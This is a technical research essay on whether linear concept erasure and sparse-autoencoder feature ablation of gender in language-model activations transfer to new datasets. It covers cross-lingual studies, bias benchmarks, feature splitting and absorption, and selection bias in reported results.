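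For a concept with two classes, such as gender in Bias in Bios, the covariance between activation and label is a multiple of the difference between the two class means, so LEACE removes one direction, the mean difference on the source dataset. It makes the class means equal on a target dataset only if the mean difference there is parallel to the one on the source dataset.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens otherwise. It uses a simple orthogonal projection, whereas LEACE generally projects at an angle. Suppose the difference between the mean activations of women and men is $(1, 0)$ on the source dataset and $(0.8, 0.6)$ on the target dataset. The projection that removes the source difference sets the first coordinate to zero, so on the target dataset the difference becomes

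$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two differences are similar, with a cosine of 0.8, but the projection still leaves 0.6 of the target difference for a classifier to use. How much this helps the classifier depends on how much the activations vary within each group. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the groups are the same size, the best linear classifier gets 62% right after the projection, compared with 69% before. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it still gets 99.9% right after the projection.

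Detection transfers easily in the same example. The first coordinate was enough to detect gender on the source dataset, and on the target dataset the groups differ by 0.8 along it. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a threshold halfway between the groups, a classifier that uses only this coordinate is right more than 99.99% of the time. So the source direction can detect gender almost perfectly on the new data, even though removing it can leave gender almost perfectly detectable.

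A more sophisticated projection such as LEACE doesn't help, because it would also subtract some multiple of $(1, 0)$ from the target difference, leaving the 0.6 unchanged. More generally, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions once someone trains a new linear classifier without regularisation. The predictions can differ if the classifier stays fixed or its training penalises large weights. Even then, if the source dataset gave the wrong direction, the solution is to find the missing directions.

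Mean differences can change even if the model represents gender in exactly the same way on both datasets. Suppose that an activation is the sum of a gender part and a profession part, and that everyone is a nurse or a professor. The mean for women minus the mean for men is then

$$\delta = g + (q_w - q_m)\,h$$

where $g$ is the gender difference, $h$ is the difference between nurses and professors, and $q_w$ and $q_m$ are the shares of women and men who are nurses. With only female nurses and male professors, $\delta = g + h$. On balanced biographies, $\delta = g$. A projection fitted to the first set removes a mixture of gender and profession, and on the second set part of $g$ survives unless $g$ and $h$ lie along the same line.

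Holstege and colleagues designed a method called SPLICE that removes the same direction as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the activations and a task label such as profession. It can't work on the fully biased set, where the gender and profession labels are identical.

The same reasoning applies to SAE features, with one difference. Zeroing a set $S$ of features reduces the mean difference by the amount those features contribute on that particular dataset:

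$$\delta' = \delta - \sum_{i \in S} \left(\bar f_i^{\,w} - \bar f_i^{\,m}\right) v_i$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,w}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,m}$ are the mean activations of feature $i$ on texts about women and men. If a pronoun feature points along $(1, 0)$ and a family feature along $(0, 1)$, a researcher whose source texts never mention family will choose only the first. On target texts where the features contribute 0.8 and 0.6, ablating the pronoun feature leaves 0.6, just as the projection did.

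### Biographies in three languages

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, found this combination of successful detection and failed removal in a real model. Their study predates the use of SAEs on language models and uses mBERT, a small multilingual model with 110 million parameters, but it is still one of the clearest tests of whether removing gender transfers.

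They collected English, French and Spanish biographies from the web, using scripts from the creators of Bias in Bios and a multilingual version of it. The French and Spanish texts weren't translations of the English ones. They averaged mBERT's last-layer activations over each biography and trained a linear gender classifier for each language. The classifiers transferred very well. On English biographies, the English classifier was right 99.3% of the time, the French one 98.1% and the Spanish one 97.3%. All three were less accurate on Spanish biographies, but the English classifier's 84.0% was still close to the Spanish classifier's 86.0%.

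Gonen and colleagues removed gender using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction it uses, and trains another classifier on what remains. The second classifier has to use a different direction, which the method also removes, and so on. They repeated this 100 times in each language, removing up to 100 of the model's 768 dimensions. They then measured how well a logistic regression could predict gender in each language.

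| Biographies | Before removal | English directions removed | French directions removed | Spanish directions removed | Always guessing "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 53.7% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

Removing gender directions left the classifier no better than guessing on biographies in the language the directions were learned from, but had little effect in other languages. After 100 directions learned from Spanish biographies were removed, the classifier still predicted gender in English biographies with 98.1% accuracy.

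Gonen and colleagues then compared the gender directions their classifiers used in English and French. The first pair had a cosine similarity of 0.777, the second 0.597 and the third 0.453, but the average absolute similarity across all pairs of English and French directions was only 0.037. So the strongest gender directions are similar in both languages, and the many weaker ones are specific to each. A classifier needs only one good shared direction to transfer, whereas removing gender from one language removes it from the other only if they share every useful direction.

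Even the strongest pair has a cosine of only 0.777, so projecting out the first French direction would leave about 0.63 of the first English direction's length, close to the 0.6 in the two-dimensional example.

The effect on profession prediction also depended on the language. Removing Spanish gender directions lowered accuracy on Spanish biographies from 57.8% to 51.8%, while removing English or French ones lowered it by less than a point. Gonen and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the correlation between gender and profession. A projection that doesn't lower accuracy on a new dataset may be removing little there.

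A change of language probably hinders transfer more than most changes of dataset, because French and Spanish mark gender on many adjectives and job titles and English mostly doesn't. Moving from web biographies to English staff pages might preserve more of the weaker directions. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a gender projection will transfer just because a gender classifier does.

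### Whether an eraser does damage elsewhere

A frozen ablation can also fail by removing something the new task needs. Fan, Sachan and colleagues tested this in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) for document embeddings, the vectors that search tools use to find similar texts. Embeddings often reflect a text's source or language, so a German summary of a court case may be closer to other German summaries than to the Italian summary of the same case.

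Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about a document's source or language from text embeddings. In one of the most striking cases, they searched for the matching summary of a Swiss court case in German or Italian. With the E5-large model, the right summary came first 17.5% of the time before the erasure and 82.6% afterwards. They fitted the eraser to the same documents they searched, so this result doesn't test whether the erasure carries over to another dataset.

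They then froze two erasers and applied them to other data. One had learned to remove the difference between congressional bills and newspaper articles, and the other the difference between LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries of court cases. They tested both with two embedding models on standard tests of legal search, news search and similarity between news texts. Performance hardly changed. The largest gain was small, from 0.197 to 0.218 on a legal test scored from 0 to 1.

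This result is encouraging because removing directions from a model's representations can have large side effects. When Fan and colleagues removed directions found by principal component analysis instead, performance on the same family of benchmarks dropped sharply. For a concept with two classes, LEACE removes only one direction out of several hundred, and it is designed to change the rest as little as possible.

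But these benchmarks don't test whether the erasers still removed anything. An eraser for the difference between bills and newspapers could remove nothing from new documents and still get the same scores. A test of transfer would need new documents from two sources and a check of whether a classifier can still tell them apart after the erasure. For gender, a test of side effects should also include tasks where gender is legitimate evidence, such as distinguishing obstetricians from cardiologists, because a transferred ablation is most likely to do damage there.

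### When two bias benchmarks disagree

Researchers often judge debiasing by a benchmark score instead of by whether a classifier can still recover gender, which can lead to a different conclusion about the same model. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, also studied mBERT and concluded that debiasing does transfer between languages.

The researchers used CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. The score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotypical sentence, so 50% is ideal. They debiased mBERT using one of four languages at a time, tested it in all four, and averaged the results over gender, race and religion. The table shows how far the scores were from 50%, in percentage points, after debiasing in English with two projection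 methods. One of these, SentenceDebias, finds the directions it removes by using sentences in which the researchers swapped words such as "he" and "she".

| Test language | Before | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| French | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| German | 9.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Dutch | 17.7 | 14.0 | 15.1 |

Over all combinations of languages, SentenceDebias reduced bias by 13% on average and INLP reduced it by only 1%. Each test used three samples of 40 sentence pairs, so one pair changes a sample's score by 2.5 points, and many of these differences are small. The bias score for English got worse after debiasing in English. Reusens and colleagues think this is overcompensation, where the debiased model too often scores the less stereotypical sentence higher.

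These results are compatible with those of Gonen and colleagues. Removing the few gender directions that languages share could change which sentence a model scores higher, while a new classifier could still predict a person's gender from the remaining directions. A lower bias score on a second dataset is therefore weaker evidence that a concept has been removed than a classifier's failure to detect it.

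An ablation can have the same effect on a model across datasets and still improve its score on one benchmark but not another, because the benchmarks cover different stereotypes. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which have very similar designs, by scoring several versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the gender items in each. Some of these versions had been debiased by other researchers. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.325, which was not statistically significant. Correcting faulty sentences and using the same format for both benchmarks raised it to 0.447.

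They then sorted the sentences by topic. Roles and behaviours, including occupations, made up 53.5% of the items in CrowS-Pairs but only 22.0% of those in StereoSet, which had more items about attitudes and personality. Giving each topic equal weight raised the correlation to 0.667.

Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 70% of pairs on every topic, and an ablation changes this to a neutral 50% for roles and 76% for all other topics. With the shares above, the CrowS-Pairs score falls from 70% to about 62%, while the StereoSet score stays at about 70%. A researcher who looked only at StereoSet would conclude that the ablation had failed to transfer, even though it had the same effect on role stereotypes in both benchmarks.

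CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet gave conflicting results for a version of BERT-base from which researchers had projected out gender directions. Its CrowS-Pairs score was 57.4%, slightly worse than the original model's 56.0%, but its StereoSet score improved from 62.2% to 56.6%. When the topics were weighted equally, it improved on both, from 60.9% to 58.4% on CrowS-Pairs and from 61.0% to 54.4% on StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs has fewer than 200 items, however, so the initial 1.4-point difference amounts to only two or three sentence pairs.

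Weighting the topics doesn't always make the benchmarks agree. Before weighting, the same kind of projection improved RoBERTa-base on both benchmarks, but after weighting, the projected model's StereoSet score was slightly worse than the original model's (66.9% compared with 66.5%). Even within the category of roles and behaviours, the correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.303 and not significant. This category is the closest to the stereotypes about nurses and professors that SAE researchers usually study, so a single benchmark is a poor basis for judging their results.

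If a frozen ablation lowers bias on one benchmark but not on another, researchers can compare the scores topic by topic and check whether the ablated features are active on the new sentences. If the features are inactive, the ablation had nothing to remove. If they are active and a newly trained classifier can no longer detect gender after the ablation, the second benchmark is probably measuring something else.

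## Why a feature that works on one dataset can fail on another

A fixed list of gender features chosen on one dataset can fail on another because people write about gender differently in the new texts. It can also fail because the SAE splits gender across several features, some of which may be inactive on every text in the first dataset. No scoring rule applied to that dataset can pick those features, however important they are elsewhere.

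In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove that a classifier that uses only a few features, trained on enough examples, should keep working on new data if the features it uses, together with those that determine the true label, have the same distribution as before. All the other features can change arbitrarily. The classifier can fail if only the features that determine the true label stay the same. For example, suppose that the label equals $x_1$ and that $x_2$ is 0 throughout the training data. A classifier that predicts $x_1$ when $x_2$ is 0 and the opposite when $x_2$ is 1 makes no mistakes in training, but gets every new example with $x_2 = 1$ wrong.

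This theorem applies to classifiers, not ablation. Ablation has stricter requirements because a newly trained classifier can also use features that were constant on the source dataset.

### Splitting

A larger SAE often has several narrower features for a concept that a small SAE represents with one, which researchers call feature splitting. Sparser SAEs also split concepts more often. Chanin and colleagues found that one of Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B has two features for the letter L, one for words that start with a lowercase "l" and one for those that start with a capital "L". To measure splitting, they trained probes on one feature, then two, then three, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The second feature helped noticeably for L but made almost no difference for N.

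On a source dataset written entirely in lowercase, the first of these features would look like a complete detector for L. Gender features could mislead a researcher in the same way. In this invented example, an SAE has one feature for "She" at the start of a sentence and another for "she" and "her" elsewhere. The figures show the average amount each feature adds to a biased probe's score for a woman.

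| Feature | Web biographies (source) | Newspaper profiles (target) |
|---|---|---|
| "She" at the start of a sentence | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| "she" and "her" elsewhere | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Zeroing only the top feature removes 83% of the pronouns' effect in the biographies but 20% in the profiles, where journalists write "she said" and "her patients".

Splitting is fairly easy to recognise and fix. Selecting features again on the target dataset would rank the second feature first, and its description would closely resemble that of the feature already on the list. Adding the second feature to the list should fix most of the problem.

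### Absorption

Absorption is harder to spot because the feature that carries the missing information seems to be about something else. It arises when one concept always comes with another, as "actress" does with "woman". Suppose the model represents an actress as $g + a$, where $g$ and $a$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, $g$ for "woman" and $a$ for everything else about the word. An SAE can represent this with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. Or it can use one feature with the direction $(g+a)/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the single feature and makes the general "woman" feature inactive on "actress".

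Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny SAE and four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one concept, present 5% of the time, occurred only with another, present 25% of the time. The broader concept's feature switched off whenever the narrower concept was present, and the narrower concept's feature pointed along the sum of both concepts' directions.

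In Gemma-2-2B, the feature for the word "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for words that start with S, about a fifth of the general S feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature usually is on S words, so it contributed about as much in the probe's direction. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

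"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. The paper's measure probably underestimates the problem, since it misses cases where several features share the missing information or where the general feature is only weakly active. But spelling is an extreme case, because "short" always starts with S. Absorption of gender seems most likely for words like "actress", "mother" and "Mrs", and less certain for "nurse", which is only correlated with gender.

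A list of gender features chosen on a dataset of professors and nurses could fail on a dataset of actors and film directors. Zeroing the general "woman" feature has no effect on the word "actress". Zeroing the "actress" feature removes the gender direction, but it also removes good evidence that the person acts for a living. A judge deciding which features to zero would probably have kept the "actress" feature because it is relevant to profession.

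In a transfer test, absorption would make the gender feature fail mostly on particular words, which a linear gender probe would still classify correctly. Adding another general gender feature wouldn't help much, because each of these words may have its own feature.

### Gender combined with a profession

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a related problem, in which larger SAEs merge separate concepts. A small SAE might represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one has to be active. In SAEs for GPT-2, some features of the larger SAEs closely resembled several features of a smaller one. A second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and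 "famous person".

A feature for female nurses, for example, would get a high score on the professor and nurse biographies but be inactive on biographies of female surgeons. A researcher could look for such features by comparing each feature's activation on women in different professions. Zeroing these features would also remove profession information on the source dataset, so accuracy there might recover less than expected.

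### Texts that a feature misses

The texts that activate a feature don't show how many similar texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collected 15 passages that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and recorded the share of the new passages that also activated it. They call this share the feature's sensitivity.

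Most features activated on most of the new passages, which imitated each feature's real examples. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

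Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. If each biography revealed gender in a single phrase, ablating a gender feature with a sensitivity of 0.86 would leave about one biography in seven unchanged. Sensitivity on a new dataset could well be lower, because the generated passages imitate the feature's own examples. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and features that needed more context than a short excerpt provides, which removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

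Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but a feature can also miss texts for no obvious reason. Researchers can test for low sensitivity before they change datasets, since an insensitive feature should already miss suitable texts in a held-out part of the source dataset. If a feature for family words is active on 90% of the source biographies that mention a husband but only 50% of such biographies in the target dataset, something about the target texts must be causing the drop.

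### What the SAE fails to rebuild

Gender can also survive in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The difference between the mean activations of women and men is

$$\delta = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,w} - \bar f_i^{\,m}\right) v_i + \left(\bar\varepsilon^{\,w} - \bar\varepsilon^{\,m}\right)$$

where $\bar\varepsilon^{\,w}$ and $\bar\varepsilon^{\,m}$ are the mean reconstruction errors for the two groups. Zeroing features changes only the sum. If the researcher adds the error back after the ablation, the last term stays, even if every feature is off.

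A linear map from the original activation can often predict much of an SAE's reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) typically explained about half of the error vector's variance this way, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. When they trained new SAEs separately on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error, the one trained on the predictable part had more interpretable features, which suggests that this part contains concepts the original SAE hadn't learned.

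*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* supports this with an experiment that adds features from a 1,536-feature GPT-2 SAE to a 768-feature one. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was missing some information altogether.

These results show that a concept could survive in the error. Engels and colleagues didn't test this for a particular concept such as gender, and the answer may depend on the dataset. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Google's general SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained for clinical text. On clinical text, the general SAEs tended to leave more linearly predictable error. A general SAE may therefore leave more information unreconstructed in medical notes than in web biographies. That would also fit the harmful-request results, where probes on the reconstruction lost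 much more accuracy on shifted data than on familiar data.

The direct check is to train a gender classifier on the SAE's error term alone, once on each dataset. If the classifier does much better on the target dataset than on the source, choosing more features from the same SAE won't solve the problem.

### A different SAE, a different list

A frozen list of features is specific to one SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of features were shared between two SAEs for Pythia-160M, and 30% between two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were still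 easy to interpret.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported a higher figure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs for GPT-2, and on average a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. The two studies used different models and SAE sizes, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share fewer features. Most features in the GPT-2 study reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared were active less often and had little effect on the model's predictions. They tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Pronouns are common, so their features are probably among the stable ones, but a feature for mentions of women's colleges might not be.

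Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features span a similar subspace in each SAE, even though the individual directions differ. Projecting out that subspace instead of zeroing features would remove far more than gender, because its effective rank is about 60% of the activation's dimensions.

Two SAEs can also both score well on benchmarks but have different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction, sparse probing and Targeted Probe Perturbation scores were often close to those of the 500-million-token SAEs. Spurious Correlation Removal scores varied more but didn't steadily improve with more data. The features were much less similar. For Gemma-2-2B, the table shows the share of features that passed the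 strict test from Paulo and Belrose's study.

| Training tokens | Basic ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The difference is less dramatic under a looser test that doesn't require similar directions. Even with 5 million tokens, matching by encoder weights and by decoder weights gave the same counterpart for 66.6% of the BatchTopK features. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens might not match perfectly either, so 100% may not be the right standard.

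Differences between SAEs can't by themselves make a frozen list of features fail on a new dataset, because the SAE stays the same when the texts change. But one successful transfer test may depend on which SAE the researcher used. Repeating the feature selection and the transfer test with several SAEs would show how much the result varies. A researcher who retrains an SAE also can't reuse the old list, even if the new SAE has the same benchmark scores.

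### New combinations of familiar concepts

The target dataset may contain only familiar concepts but combine them in new ways. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts, of which at most two are present at a time. The training data pair the first with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A classifier trained to recognise the first concept can partly rely on the second, because the first never appears without the second in training. This fails when the test data pair the first with the third. If the concepts were "woman", "hospital" and "laboratory", a classifier for women might fail on women who work in laboratories.

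Their case for sparse coding starts from the fact that an SAE's encoder is a fixed formula, fitted to the combinations in its training data. Sparse coding instead solves a new problem for each activation $x$:

$$h^\star = \arg\min_h\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Wh\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

Here $W$ contains the concept directions and $h$ gives the strength of each concept. If 100 out of a million concepts are present at once, this kind of method needs, in theory, about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Language models often have a few thousand dimensions, which is enough for this kind of method but not for a linear one.

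In practice, sparse coding also has to learn the directions $W$. With up to 500 synthetic concepts, sparse coding with directions learned by a classical algorithm reached an accuracy of 0.92 on the withheld combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. But with 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the advantage over the linear probe disappeared. When sparse coding used the true directions, its accuracy was about 0.97 at every size tested.

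Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. It averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text datasets, three of them sets of professions from Bias in Bios, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. The test texts were new but of the same kind as the training texts. They say no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts from training. The biased professor and nurse set comes close, but its combinations are new only to the probe, since the SAE has presumably seen female professors and male nurses in its training data.

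Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of gender and profession should reveal this kind of failure. A list of features chosen on biographies of female nurses and male professors might work on female dietitians but fail on female engineers, even though the biographies in both groups use the same pronouns.

### Proposed remedies

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce splitting and absorption. Their features come in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. In the version with 16,384 features that Ghosh and colleagues trained, the smallest group has 512. If a general "woman" feature in that group didn't fire on "actress" because a narrow feature outside the group did, the group would reconstruct "actress" badly, which training penalizes.

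The results so far are mixed. These autoencoders showed an advantage in removing spurious correlations in only one of two language models. Tian and colleagues found that the autoencoders' sensitivity still declines as they get wider, as it does for the other designs. Neither result comes from a frozen transfer test.

To address unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues propose pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE's reconstructions were almost as good as those of an ordinary SAE, and its SAEBench scores were competitive. But SAEBench doesn't test frozen transfer, and a feature that is stable across random starting weights may not be stable across datasets. The English "living room" feature, for example, could reappear in every SAE and still be inactive on French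 text.

Some direct evidence supports training an SAE on texts like those in the target dataset. Smith and colleagues tested their chat-finetuned SAEs on shifted data and found a partial improvement. However, they tested only detection. Finetuning also changes the SAE, so features selected beforehand may no longer represent the same concepts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recommends trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. For gender ablation, a small SAE might keep pronouns together in one feature but leave rarer cues in the reconstruction error, while a large one might learn the rarer cues but split the pronouns across several features. The size that works best on the source dataset may therefore not work best on the target.

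## How choosing the best of several features changes the reported result

A researcher who tries ten features, or ten SAEs, and reports the one with the best score will usually report a score that is too high. Some candidates score well partly by luck, and picking the top score favours the lucky ones. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that the effect is worst when many candidates are nearly tied for first place.

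The best of several features can do worse on a new dataset because it first scored well by luck. It may also suit the source dataset in particular, or the researcher may have picked it after seeing how every candidate did on the target. Testing on more texts from the source dataset helps only with the first problem.

### Luck in the test

Suppose that ten gender features all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each one on its own sample of 100 texts. (These figures, like the others in this section that come without a source, are illustrative.) The standard error of each score is

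$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature will look about 6 points too good, at 86%. On new texts it will average 80%, like the other nine. With 1,000 texts per feature, the standard error is 1.3 points and the winner looks only about 2 points too good.

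Researchers usually test all the features on the same texts, which reduces the problem. If the sample happens to contain many easy biographies, all ten scores rise together, which gives no feature an advantage. Only the texts that one feature classifies correctly and another doesn't affect which feature scores highest. Two features with 80% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 32% of the texts. Two pronoun features might disagree on only 10%, and the accuracy of the best of ten such features would then be overstated by about 3.4 points instead of 6.

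Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of sharing in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the rewrite that scored best on a small set of questions. Between 44% and 60% of the noise variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. The rest was common to all the rewrites, because each was compared with the same earlier instructions on the same questions. For equally good candidates, this much sharing would reduce the winner's curse by roughly a quarter to a third.

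The remaining bias was large. After many rounds of selection on the same 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Choosing features for ablation usually takes one round and uses more texts, so luck should matter less. But a researcher who checks the accuracy on balanced data, adjusts the number of features and checks again is also selecting over several rounds.

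Chanin measured the noise in the Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) scores by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The table shows the results for an SAE with 65,000 features. It also shows how much the best score from ten identical SAEs would overstate their performance, which is 1.54 times the standard deviation.

| Score and number of ablated features | Mean | Standard deviation | Excess of the best of ten | Smallest reliable difference between two SAEs |
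|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

The last column is Chanin's threshold for comparing two SAEs scored once each. It applies when the researcher picked the two in advance, so the best and worst of a large group would have to differ by more.

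Retraining an SAE with a different random seed adds further variation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, with different seeds. In each of the three rounds, a different variant had the highest SCR, both with 5 ablated features and with 10. Training each variant only once would have produced a single winner and hidden this variation. If the four variants were equally good, three different winners would occur 37.5% of the time, so the result gives no reason to think that any of them is best.

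### Features that suit one dataset

Even a perfectly measured score can mislead if a feature works unusually well on the source dataset. One way to separate this from luck is to write the score of feature $i$ as

$$\text{score}_i = \mu + g_i + d_i + e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the candidate features, $g_i$ is the feature's general advantage on any dataset, $d_i$ is its extra advantage on this dataset, and $e_i$ is sampling noise. Call the variances of the last three terms $G$, $D$ and $E$. On a new dataset the feature keeps $g_i$, but the other two terms take new values. If all the terms are independent and normal, the winner's expected lead over the average feature is

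$$\text{lead on new dataset} = \frac{G}{G + D + E} \times \text{lead on source dataset}$$

If the standard deviations are 3 points for the general effect, 4 for the dataset-specific effect and 1.5 for noise, the general effect accounts for 9/(9 + 16 + 2.25), or 0.33, of the variance. A lead of 8 points, which is the average for the best of ten features, would then shrink to about 2.6 on a new dataset.

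Collecting more texts from the same source reduces only $E$. With unlimited texts, the fraction rises to 9/25, so a lead of 8 points still shrinks to 2.9. Using several source datasets works better because it also reduces $D$. If the researcher took the same total number of texts from four datasets instead of one and ranked the features by their average score, the best of ten would lead by only 6.0 points on average. It would keep 3.5 of those points on a new dataset, more than a feature chosen using one dataset would keep.

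Hu and Tang use a formula of the same form but without a dataset-specific term, because their held-out questions came from the same dataset. Their formula is also known as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. With 16 questions, the best rewrite in each round kept between 1% and 51% of its lead on held-out questions.

Hu and Tang also found that the version of the formula that assumes a normal distribution was too optimistic when a few candidates were extremely bad. SAE feature scores are unlikely to be normally distributed either, because most features have nothing to do with gender and a few respond to pronouns. A pronoun feature that scores far above the rest might keep nearly all of its lead on other English biographies. But a large lead can also be specific to the dataset, as with the "living room" feature that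 Kantamneni and colleagues tested in English and French.

A researcher with two labelled datasets can estimate the fraction by scoring every candidate on both. If the scores vary by similar amounts on the two datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals $G/(G+D+E)$. A correlation of 0.9 would be a good reason to trust the source ranking, while a correlation of 0.2 would mean that most of the winner's lead will disappear. The estimate applies only to new datasets that differ from the source about as much as the second one does.

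### Choosing after seeing the target results

Suppose a researcher takes the five best gender features from the source dataset and ablates each one on the target. Each has a 30% chance of working there, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$$

A researcher who reports the best of the five will therefore report a success 83% of the time. One who must choose a feature beforehand, with no way to tell the five apart, will succeed 30% of the time. With 20 features, at least one would work 99.9% of the time. Choosing the best raises the success rate less if the features are near-copies, because near-copies tend to work or fail together.

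If the best of five features works on the target, the SAE contains a useful feature, but we still don't know whether anyone could have picked it using only the source data. That matters to a researcher without gender labels on the target, who can't tell which of the five worked.

Even a huge search can provide strong evidence that a good feature exists. Heindrich and colleagues' search on SQuAD missed features that detected unanswerable questions with over 80% accuracy on other datasets. Luck doesn't explain those scores, because the best of 131,000 useless features tested on 2,000 balanced examples would reach only about 55%.

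Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) name these problems in *Valuing Winners*, a study of experiments that compare several treatments. Suppose a researcher's chosen feature scores 88% in a test but has a true accuracy of 82%, while the best feature has a true accuracy of 84%. The "selective" winner's curse is the 6-point gap between the chosen feature's score and its own true accuracy. The "global" winner's curse is the 4-point gap between that score and the best feature's true accuracy. The regret is the 2 points lost by choosing the wrong feature, and it always equals the selective curse minus the global one.

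For frozen transfer, the regret is the difference in performance on the target dataset between the best available feature and the one chosen on the source. A more accurate estimate of the chosen feature's performance removes the exaggeration from the reported result, but only choosing a better feature can reduce the regret.

### Selection in published evaluations

Karvonen and colleagues report accuracies after ablation from their best SAE in each case, which makes the results look better than a typical SAE's. Luck probably explains only a small part of this, because accuracy rose by far more than luck would usually add. More importantly, they used the balanced labels to identify the best SAE, and a researcher without those labels might have picked a worse one.

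The requirement that the biased probe reach 60% accuracy on both concepts shifts the results in the same direction. The two accuracies can add up to at most 150%, so neither can exceed 90%. The probe therefore always relies on both concepts to some degree, which makes it a good candidate for repair.

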